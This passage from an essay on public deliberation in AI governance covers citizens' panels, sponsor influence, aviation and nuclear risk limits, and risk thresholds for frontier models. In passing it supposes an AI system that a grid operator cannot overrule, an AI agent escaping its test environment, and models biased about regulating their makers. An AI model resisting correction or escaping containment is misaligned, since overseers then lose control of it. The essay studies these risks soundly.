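| People's Panel | November 2023 | 11 | The summit and its fringe events | Some, through the summit |
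| Colorado poll | October 2025 | 254 | Predictive algorithms | Almost none |
| Forum on agents | November 2025 | 503 | Uses and value of AI agents | A little, through high-stakes tasks |
| Swiss assembly | November 2025 | 40 | Participants' choice | Plenty, but little information about it |
| Global Dialogues | 2025 | Over 6,000 | Everyday life with AI | A little, through questions on trust |

Kestin and Soares ran a survey at Harvard that asked directly about extinction, but its respondents were self-selected, were not a representative sample, and had not heard equally from both sides.

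By December 2026, there was hardly any evidence of what a representative, well-informed group of citizens would conclude about loss of control, weapons or superintelligence. More ambitious exercises have been proposed. Democracy Without Borders describes a coalition's plan for a global deliberative poll of 10,000 people from over 100 countries, and *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a world assembly on how fast AI should advance.

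Despite the lack of such panels, citizens can discuss hypothetical systems. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, a study accepted for publication in April 2026, describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered an AI system for sharing out electricity during brownouts. The organisers used speculative fiction to make the system easier to imagine. A jury could examine loss of control similarly, starting with a story about a grid operator who tries to overrule the AI system and fails.

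### How much does silence prove?

Organisers' choice of subjects affects what participants discuss, and this *agenda effect* makes it hard to interpret what participants leave out. If organisers ask a panel about AI in hiring and nobody mentions catastrophic risks, that doesn't show that participants are unconcerned about them.

Suppose an observer is undecided about whether a panel's members care about catastrophic AI risk, and the members never mention it. How much their silence should change the observer's mind depends on how likely they would have been to raise the subject if they cared. The percentages here are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures.

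| What the organisers ask | Concerned panel raises catastrophe | Indifferent panel raises it | Chance the panel is indifferent, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should chatbots behave? | 10% | 2% | 52% |
| Which AI issues matter most? | 50% | 10% | 64% |
| Which AI catastrophes, if any, worry you? | 90% | 20% | 89% |

On these figures, silence at the Meta forum would barely change the observer's mind. The Swiss assembly's silence is better evidence, but still far from conclusive. Only answers to the third question would settle much, and organisers have not asked it.

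Small panels are another reason for caution because they can miss minority concerns by chance. If one person in ten cared mainly about weapons, a random panel of 11 would include none of them about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). A panel of 40 would miss them only about 1% of the time, but the members who cared mainly about weapons might still lose the vote on which issues to pursue.

Organisers sometimes narrow the agenda deliberately. The AI Fringe, whose events the People's Panel attended, set out to widen the discussion beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI. In the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*, the panel's conveners say they began with AI that people already encounter, such as smart speakers, social media and job application portals. This is a good way to help newcomers talk confidently, because they can draw on experience, but it means they spend the first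 part of a short week on familiar harms.

### What deliberation changes

Ordinary polls suggest that many people worry about loss of control. In the survey that preceded the Swiss assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. That is in line with the polls Trippenbach and colleagues cite. More of the Swiss survey's respondents were this concerned about malicious uses such as hacking (81%) and about deepfakes and disinformation (77%), and slightly fewer about job losses (59%).

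The Swiss survey also asked people to choose up to two priorities for AI policy. About 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about 17% chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. These percentages are estimated from the two priorities' shares of all choices, which were 21.3% and 9.1%. The estimates assume nearly two choices per respondent on average, because 68% of respondents chose data protection and it received 36.4% of all choices.

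The assembly's priorities were very different. Work became one of its five issues and accounted for four of the 20 proposals, while dangerous AI did not become an issue of its own. Deliberation may have persuaded participants that jobs mattered more. But survey respondents only had to tick "uncontrolled or dangerous AI", while assembly participants had to raise the subject, persuade the others and write down what Switzerland should do about it. They could have been worried about the danger without knowing what to propose.

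The survey had a response rate of only about 10%, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt unfamiliar with AI. Of the respondents, 44.0% had a university-level education, compared with 49.2% of those available for all four days. The weighted draw overcorrected for this difference, reducing the share to 37.5% among the final 40. It could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as an interest in discussing politics with strangers.

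The Meta forum allows a better comparison because it asked the same people the same questions before and after they deliberated. Deliberation moved views of AI's overall impact by four to nine points. These changes are noticeable, but they suggest that people's first answers had some value. Stanford's researchers also stress that an opinion that stays the same after people hear the opposing arguments is still informative.

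Swiss participants also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, but at the Harvard event the average estimate of the risk rose. Discussion can evidently move opinion in either direction. A group may become more optimistic after a weekend discussing helpful chatbots and less optimistic after an evening discussing extinction. A panel on frontier risk would therefore need to hear from both people who expect a catastrophe and people who think the idea far-fetched.

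Participants in a deliberation can also set conditions that a simple poll would miss. A poll might have found that people oppose AI agents in medicine, but participants in the 2025 forum would consider them if the agents had to ask for approval. Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how the public might judge different regulatory proposals. This seems right for policies with many details, though a broad indication is enough to show that most people are worried.

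### Who pays, and who sets the question

AI companies have paid for many of these exercises. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A company can influence the result by choosing a question whose possible answers are all acceptable to it. Meta asked how chatbots should engage with users. Participants could have recommended blander chatbots, but they were not given a proposal to release fewer models or delay the next one.

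Meta also chose the four countries, all with many Meta users. This choice is reasonable for a company consulting its customers, but it leaves out people in poorer countries who may never use the product and would still share the risk of a global catastrophe.

To guard against cruder kinds of influence, outsiders vetted the briefings, participants questioned competing experts, and Stanford rather than Meta ran the method. The growing agreement that chatbots repeat biases is a mild sign that these safeguards worked, since Meta is unlikely to have wanted that result. CIP, one of the groups that vetted the 2025 forum's briefing materials for balance, also announced a partnership with the forum. This may not have affected its judgement, but a reviewer with no stake in the forum's success would be more reassuring.

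Universities and charities have interests too. The EPFL AI Center and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, funded the Swiss assembly. One of the center's professors gave the opening talk, which covered Swiss AI projects, and spoke again the next day. The assembly's proposals to policymakers included long-term funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example of a recipient. The funding proposal also named Apertus, a Swiss open model that EPFL helped build.

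Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who had been subtly steered might have given the same rating. The proposal to fund universities could also have come about without steering. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. People who trusted universities might well have wanted to fund them whoever gave the talk.

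An organisation that fears human extinction would bring the opposite bias to a panel, and could choose alarming scenarios and invite the most persuasive pessimists. One remedy would be for two sponsors who disagree, such as an AI company and a group that wants to stop frontier development, to write the question and briefing together. If they could not agree on a question, each could write one. Participants should also be able to add their own proposals, including ones the sponsor does not intend to carry out.

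### Did anyone act on the results?

OpenAI kept its promise to respond to the 2023 survey. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing and clearer explanation. Most of the other activities it listed, such as its Red Teaming Network and grants for ten teams working on public input, were already under way. It set no date for the new tests and did not say which of CIP's six recommendations it would adopt. It had, though, heard some participants' worries directly at the roundtable that followed the survey.

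In 2023 CIP and Anthropic ran a similar exercise, asking about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it said it had added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. This was a small change for the company, so it does not show that a company would follow recommendations on catastrophic risk, which might involve delaying a product.

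The companies behind the 2025 forum on agents welcomed its findings. Cohere's chief AI officer said they showed the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer said the forum showed how companies and researchers could make agents responsive to users, but neither announced a change to a product.

The People's Panel had no committed audience. At its final presentation, the deputy head of TechUK, a trade association, called it the most important AI event of his week. Connected by Data's *People's Panel Bulletin* (2024) reports that the organisers later wrote a two-page brief on the recommendations for a TechUK conference, and that several members joined discussions about AI in education. These activities affected the members and their audiences, but fell far short of establishing a global governing body. The United Nations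 did create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in 2025, but governments had been discussing such bodies independently of the People's Panel, so it is hard to credit a panel of 11 people in England with much influence on the outcome.

The Swiss proposals came out in February 2026, and the organisers described them as a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection. No authority had promised to respond to them. The Cambridge board on recombinant DNA had more influence because the city council was waiting for its advice. An AI panel is more likely to influence a decision if a government or company promises beforehand to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and does not make the decision until then.

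## Should the public decide which catastrophic risks come first and how much risk is acceptable?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and they seldom state it as a number. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators set the limits and anyone can look them up.

### Numerical limits in older industries

The US Federal Aviation Administration says that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers derived this limit from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once every million flight-hours, and about a tenth of them, or one every 10 million flight-hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The engineers assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures this severe, so each could have at most a hundredth of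 that probability, or one in a billion.

Most of this is arithmetic, but it starts from a choice to accept the accident rate of the time as good enough for new aircraft. A regulator who wanted flying to become ten times safer would have followed the same steps and arrived at one in 10 billion.

Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep adding precautions until the cost of adding more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

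Public argument helped to get these limits published. After a long inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the inquiry's inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety authorities publish the levels of risk they considered tolerable. They did so in 1988, invited comments, and issued a revised version in 1992. Officials still set the limits, but the public could see and dispute them.

### What a capability threshold leaves unstated

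A capability threshold specifies something a model might be able to do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards a company must have in place once a model can do it. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds more generally as predefined notions of risk that indicate when a company needs to do more.

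Developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before release. They can't directly test the chance that somebody will use it to kill a million people. That chance also depends on how many people want to do so, how many get past the safeguards, and how quickly health services respond. Two companies could therefore apply the same capability threshold and accept very different risks, without either knowing how much risk it had accepted.

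A risk threshold directly sets how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They propose that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the risk limits.

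Some developers assess only how much risk a new model adds to what already exists, rather than setting an absolute limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise gradually without being noticed. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases that all pass the test can multiply the risk by 2.6.

### Who should set the limit?

At a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit, experts from AI companies, government and the nuclear and aviation industries agreed that risk thresholds contain value judgements, according to an article for the OECD by Choi and Rogers (2025). The experts noted that expressing a threshold as a probability can hide these judgements, and they wanted the public involved in setting thresholds. Some doubted that anyone could set aviation-style limits for something as new as frontier AI. Others replied that nuclear power was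 also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

Companies have done little to involve the public so far. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define intolerable risks with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 0% for consultation because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable. Campaigners for limits on AI tend to ask experts rather than the public. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed-door session where 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify the risks that nobody should take.

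Experts generally prefer to involve several kinds of stakeholder in setting thresholds, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds received the lowest average rating, −1.43. Leaving the decision to governments alone averaged −0.42.

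The experts surveyed seem to have been less keen on input from the general public. If the survey's charts list answers by popularity, as they appear to, the public was the least popular of six possible sources of input, just below AI companies, and people's preferences were the least popular of nine ways to justify a threshold. This ranking doesn't show that experts opposed either idea. But someone who wants "stakeholders" involved may be thinking of universities and charities rather than a random sample of citizens.

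The survey's organisers also held an online consultation open to everyone. It attracted 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. An open invitation to discuss a technical subject mostly reaches people who already follow that subject.

### Which risks come first?

Choi and Rogers report that developers often set thresholds for the same few dangers: biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously. Participants at the summit warned of groupthink. A public panel could ask for a threshold for another danger, such as a model that would let a few people run a country's police.

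Ranking the dangers requires both facts and values. Suppose a government can afford to remove either a 1% chance of an epidemic that kills a million people or a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction, but not both. The expected deaths are 10,000 from the epidemic and 80,000 from extinction, so someone who simply counts lives would choose to remove the extinction risk. Someone who distrusts tiny probabilities might choose to remove the epidemic risk instead. If experts then revised the chance of extinction to one in a million, its expected deaths would fall to 8,000, and both people might choose to remove the epidemic risk.

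A panel's ranking could therefore go out of date with the next forecast. Members would do better to agree on rules for weighing risks, such as how much extra weight to give a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Officials could then apply those rules to new estimates.

The risk estimates themselves should not come from the public, because a vote is not a good way to find out how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2024 survey reported in *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, Australians ranked AI as the third most likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change and ahead of pandemics. But the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the existential risk from engineered pandemics is about 30 times higher than that from either nuclear war or climate change, though he may be wrong.

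### How safe do Australians want AI to be?

A later round of the Australian survey asked about acceptable risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It adds that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation by forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates.

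It's unclear what these ratios compare, because Noetel describes the risk of flying both as a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight and as about 150 deaths a year. The ratio of 4,000 fits the yearly deaths: 150 times 4,000 is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, which matches his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day.

Nobody expects AI to kill 600,000 people every year. The number is an average across possible futures, in most of which no such catastrophe happens. Estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament roughly reproduce it. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. For a population of 8 billion:

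1. Extinction contributes 0.38% of 8 billion, or about 30 million expected deaths.
2. Smaller catastrophes contribute the remaining 1.62% of 800 million, or about 13 million.
3. The total of 43 million, spread over 75 years, is about 580,000 a year, or 3,900 times aviation's 150.

The tournament's AI experts gave estimates of 3% and 12%. By the same method, these make AI about 28,000 times as deadly as flying. Both ratios therefore depend mostly on the disputed chance of extinction.

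The ratio also depends on the unit. If AI causes an average of 600,000 deaths a year, each person's annual risk of dying from it is about 1 in 13,000.

| What is compared | Risk from AI | Risk from flying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide in a year | 600,000 | 150 | 4,000 |
| A year of AI and one flight, for one person | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 30 million | About 2,300 |
| A year of AI and ten flights, for one person | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 3 million | About 230 |

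On these estimates, AI is far more dangerous than flying whichever unit is used, so Noetel's main point still holds, but the "4,000 times" figure depends on the unit.

A bigger problem is that respondents give up nothing by saying that AI should be as safe as flying. Other questions in the survey posed trade-offs. Noetel reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

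The other half did not refuse, although a 1% risk is enormous by aviation standards. If a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, a 1% risk means 8 million expected deaths, as many as commercial flying would cause in about 53,000 years. Since 94% of respondents asked for aviation-level safety and only 50% refused this gamble, at least 44% must have asked for that safety without refusing the gamble. Perhaps the benefits changed their minds, or perhaps 1% sounded small. Members of a panel could notice the conflict and decide which answer they meant, whereas a survey only records both answers.

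### South Korea's two reactors

In 2017 the South Korean government let a deliberative poll decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on a promise to scrap them, but builders had already completed nearly 30% of the work, at a cost of about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). The government paused construction and committed to following the result, though no law required it to.

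A neutral committee led by a former Supreme Court judge ran the process. It surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 of them to represent the population. The 471 who completed the process studied material from both sides for about a month, then met for three days in October to question experts and talk in small groups.

| Participants' opinion | Finish the reactors | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
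| At the start | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| On arriving at the final meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| At the end | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

When the organisers asked all participants to choose, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to stop, a gap well outside the 3.6-point margin of error. Moon accepted the result and construction resumed. But 53% of participants wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in general, and the government cited this in continuing its planned phase-out. Yoon Suk-yeol, who became president in 2022, abandoned the phase-out. In December 2025, the regulator licensed the first of the two reactors to operate.

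Participants in the poll reached their own conclusion, rejecting what the president had promised. The poll also shows that citizens can settle a dispute about a hazardous technology in about three months if the government commits beforehand to following the result. However, the commitment covered only the two reactors, and the participants' broader preference guided policy only while a government that shared it was in power.

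Participants had an easier question than an AI panel would, because engineers had decades of experience with reactors, the regulator already had safety limits, and everybody knew roughly what stopping would cost. Nobody asked participants what probability of a meltdown they would accept. A national sample of 471 can also include hardly anyone who lives next to the site.

### Proposals from 2026

Several proposals would give the public a role in decisions about frontier AI. The fastest comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. In August, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggested consulting the world in three tiers:

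1. AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months, showing where regions disagree.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies take up the main issues, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly then approves, amends or replaces the draft.

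If time runs out, the world at least has the first draft. The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners still invoke.

In September, Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on a narrower question, the pace of frontier AI. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Several companies' leaders had just said development should slow down, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. Landemore and Tang argue that each needs a witness it trusts to confirm that the others are slowing down. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies can do this, partly because those evaluators judge models against thresholds the companies wrote.

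The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which ran the People's Panel on AI. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. It launched a white paper in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By September it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. These assemblies could reach people whom a single global panel would miss, but the campaign has no formal power over the UN dialogue.

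Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a national council that would include 100 representative citizens serving two-year terms. After three months of training, the council would choose three AI "constitutions", or sets of principles for models, from a pool supplied partly by frontier AI companies, but members would not write the constitutions themselves.

Assemblies can decide in advance what risks are acceptable, because that takes careful discussion of values and there is time for it. They should not diagnose why an AI agent has escaped its test environment, which takes specialists, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information. They also can't run an emergency response, but they can set its limits beforehand. For example, an assembly might let a regulator suspend a model for 14 days without a court order, as long as the regulator publishes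 its reasons. After the emergency, the assembly could meet again to judge whether the regulator had kept to those limits.

### From a panel's tolerance to a release rule

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a panel considers attacks in which someone uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills at least a million people. After hearing about the benefits of frontier models and the downsides of delaying them, its members decide to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year from all frontier models combined. Turning that limit into a rule for one model takes several more steps.

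| Step | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the total limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | The panel |
| Divide it between models | Ten models, so 1 in 100,000 each | The regulator |
| Estimate how many people a year would seriously try, using this model | 20 | Intelligence and crime specialists |
| Estimate how much the model's help adds to each person's chance of making the weapon | 0.5 percentage points | Biologists, from trials with novices |
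| Estimate the chance that such a weapon kills a million people | 1% | Epidemiologists |
| Calculate the share of attackers who may get past the safeguards | 1% | Arithmetic |
| Add a safety margin | Five times stricter, so 0.2% | The panel, with advice on how wrong the estimates could be |
| Choose a test | About 1,500 skilled testers all fail | Statisticians |

The model's yearly risk is the number of people who try, multiplied by the share who get past the safeguards, the added chance of success and the chance of a million deaths. If 1% get past, that is 20 × 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.01, which is exactly 1 in 100,000. The safety margin lowers the permitted share from 1% to 0.2%. If 1,500 independent testers try as hard as real attackers would and none succeeds, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.2%.

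This rule would be hard to meet. The safeguard in Anthropic's public challenge would have fallen short even without the safety margin, since four of the 339 participants (1.2%) beat it. If none had beaten it, that would only have shown that the share of people who could was below about 0.9%. A company could instead reduce what the model knows. If the model's help added only 0.05 percentage points, the permitted share would rise to 2%, and a test in which about 150 people all failed to beat the safeguard would be enough to show that it met the rule.

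The same calculation gives a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Without safeguards, the model's help would be allowed to add at most 0.001 percentage points, including the safety margin. A trial with a few hundred novices could not measure an effect that small, so in practice the regulator would have to require safeguards for any model that might help.

Experts supply most of the numbers, but they may disagree widely. If one team expects 20 serious attackers and another expects 200, the permitted share changes tenfold. The panel can't tell which team is right, but it can decide beforehand what to do when experts disagree, such as using the more pessimistic estimate. It can also choose the safety margin, which the EU Code requires and which companies often leave out, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Both choices depend on whether people would rather risk a needless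 delay or an avoidable disaster.

### Objections to public risk-setting

Speed is less of a problem when a panel sets one limit for a regulator to apply to every model. The panel's view could still become outdated, since people might accept more risk if AI began to cure common cancers, or less after a near miss. A new panel could review the limit each year, which would address this without delaying each release.

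Experts could also steer a panel by how they present the risk. The public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on the format of the question, and a panel's tolerance might depend on it just as heavily. In the Tech Policy Press proposal, AI experts from government and industry would write the training materials, which would give them a great deal of influence. South Korea's organisers let both sides present their case. They could have gone further by giving half the participants the risk as a percentage and the other half the same risk as an expected number of deaths. If the two halves then set very different limits, the panel would know it needed more discussion before anyone relied on its answer.

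Companies or foreign governments might try to manipulate the members. Random selection helps because lobbyists don't know whom to approach until the draw. After that, they have little time if the members meet for three days, but plenty if the members serve for two years. An online consultation may have no fixed membership, so someone could use AI agents to submit thousands of opinions under false names. Checking identities would discourage people who have good reason to fear their government.

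Another difficulty with Landemore's first tier is that the companies whose power is in question would run it, using their own chatbots to ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges that this would give the draft limited legitimacy. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with people in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent and tended to flatten differences between cultures. She suggests having several models debate the draft to record their disagreements, and having people deliberate on it and correct it later. She also points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations improved them rather than discarding them.

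That reply is less reassuring if the first draft governs a technology whose mistakes may be irreversible. Several models could also share a bias, particularly about how strictly to regulate their makers. Independent researchers should therefore choose the questions and receive all the answers, with names removed. They could have people read a random sample of the answers and compare it with the models' summary. If 30% of people in the sample wanted development to stop and the models' summary described this as a fringe view, readers would have reason not to trust it.

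A huge number of participants would not make the result representative either. Suppose 60% of the world's adults want a strict limit on AI, but only 40% of chatbot users do. A survey of a billion users would put support at almost exactly 40%, which is 20 points too low for adults as a whole. Landemore notes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. This shows that companies can reach people quickly, but everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Anthropic's product.

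The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should focus on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour, rather than on randomly chosen panels. A union or political party can keep pressing a government for years after a panel has disbanded. This is a good reason to involve such organisations in following up a panel's decisions, but a weaker reason to let them set the limit on acceptable risk, because their members are not a cross-section of the people at risk.

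The hardest objection to answer is that an assembly has no power over states. South Korea's participants could decide what happened to two reactors because their government controlled the project and had agreed to follow their decision. No global assembly could make the United States or China slow down. Landemore and Tang reply that force may be unnecessary because the AI race resembles a stag hunt in game theory. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, which they all prefer, but any hunter who expects the others to give up will settle for a hare.

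Suppose two countries each get 4 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by slowing down if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. A trusted witness could raise that confidence from 50% to 90% and so change both countries' decisions without punishing anyone.

But if racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and a witness would make no difference. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military dominance, and thinks catastrophe unlikely, will disagree. Persuading it would take either better evidence of the danger or penalties that only other governments could impose. An assembly could not impose them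 even if it were right about how much risk humanity should accept.
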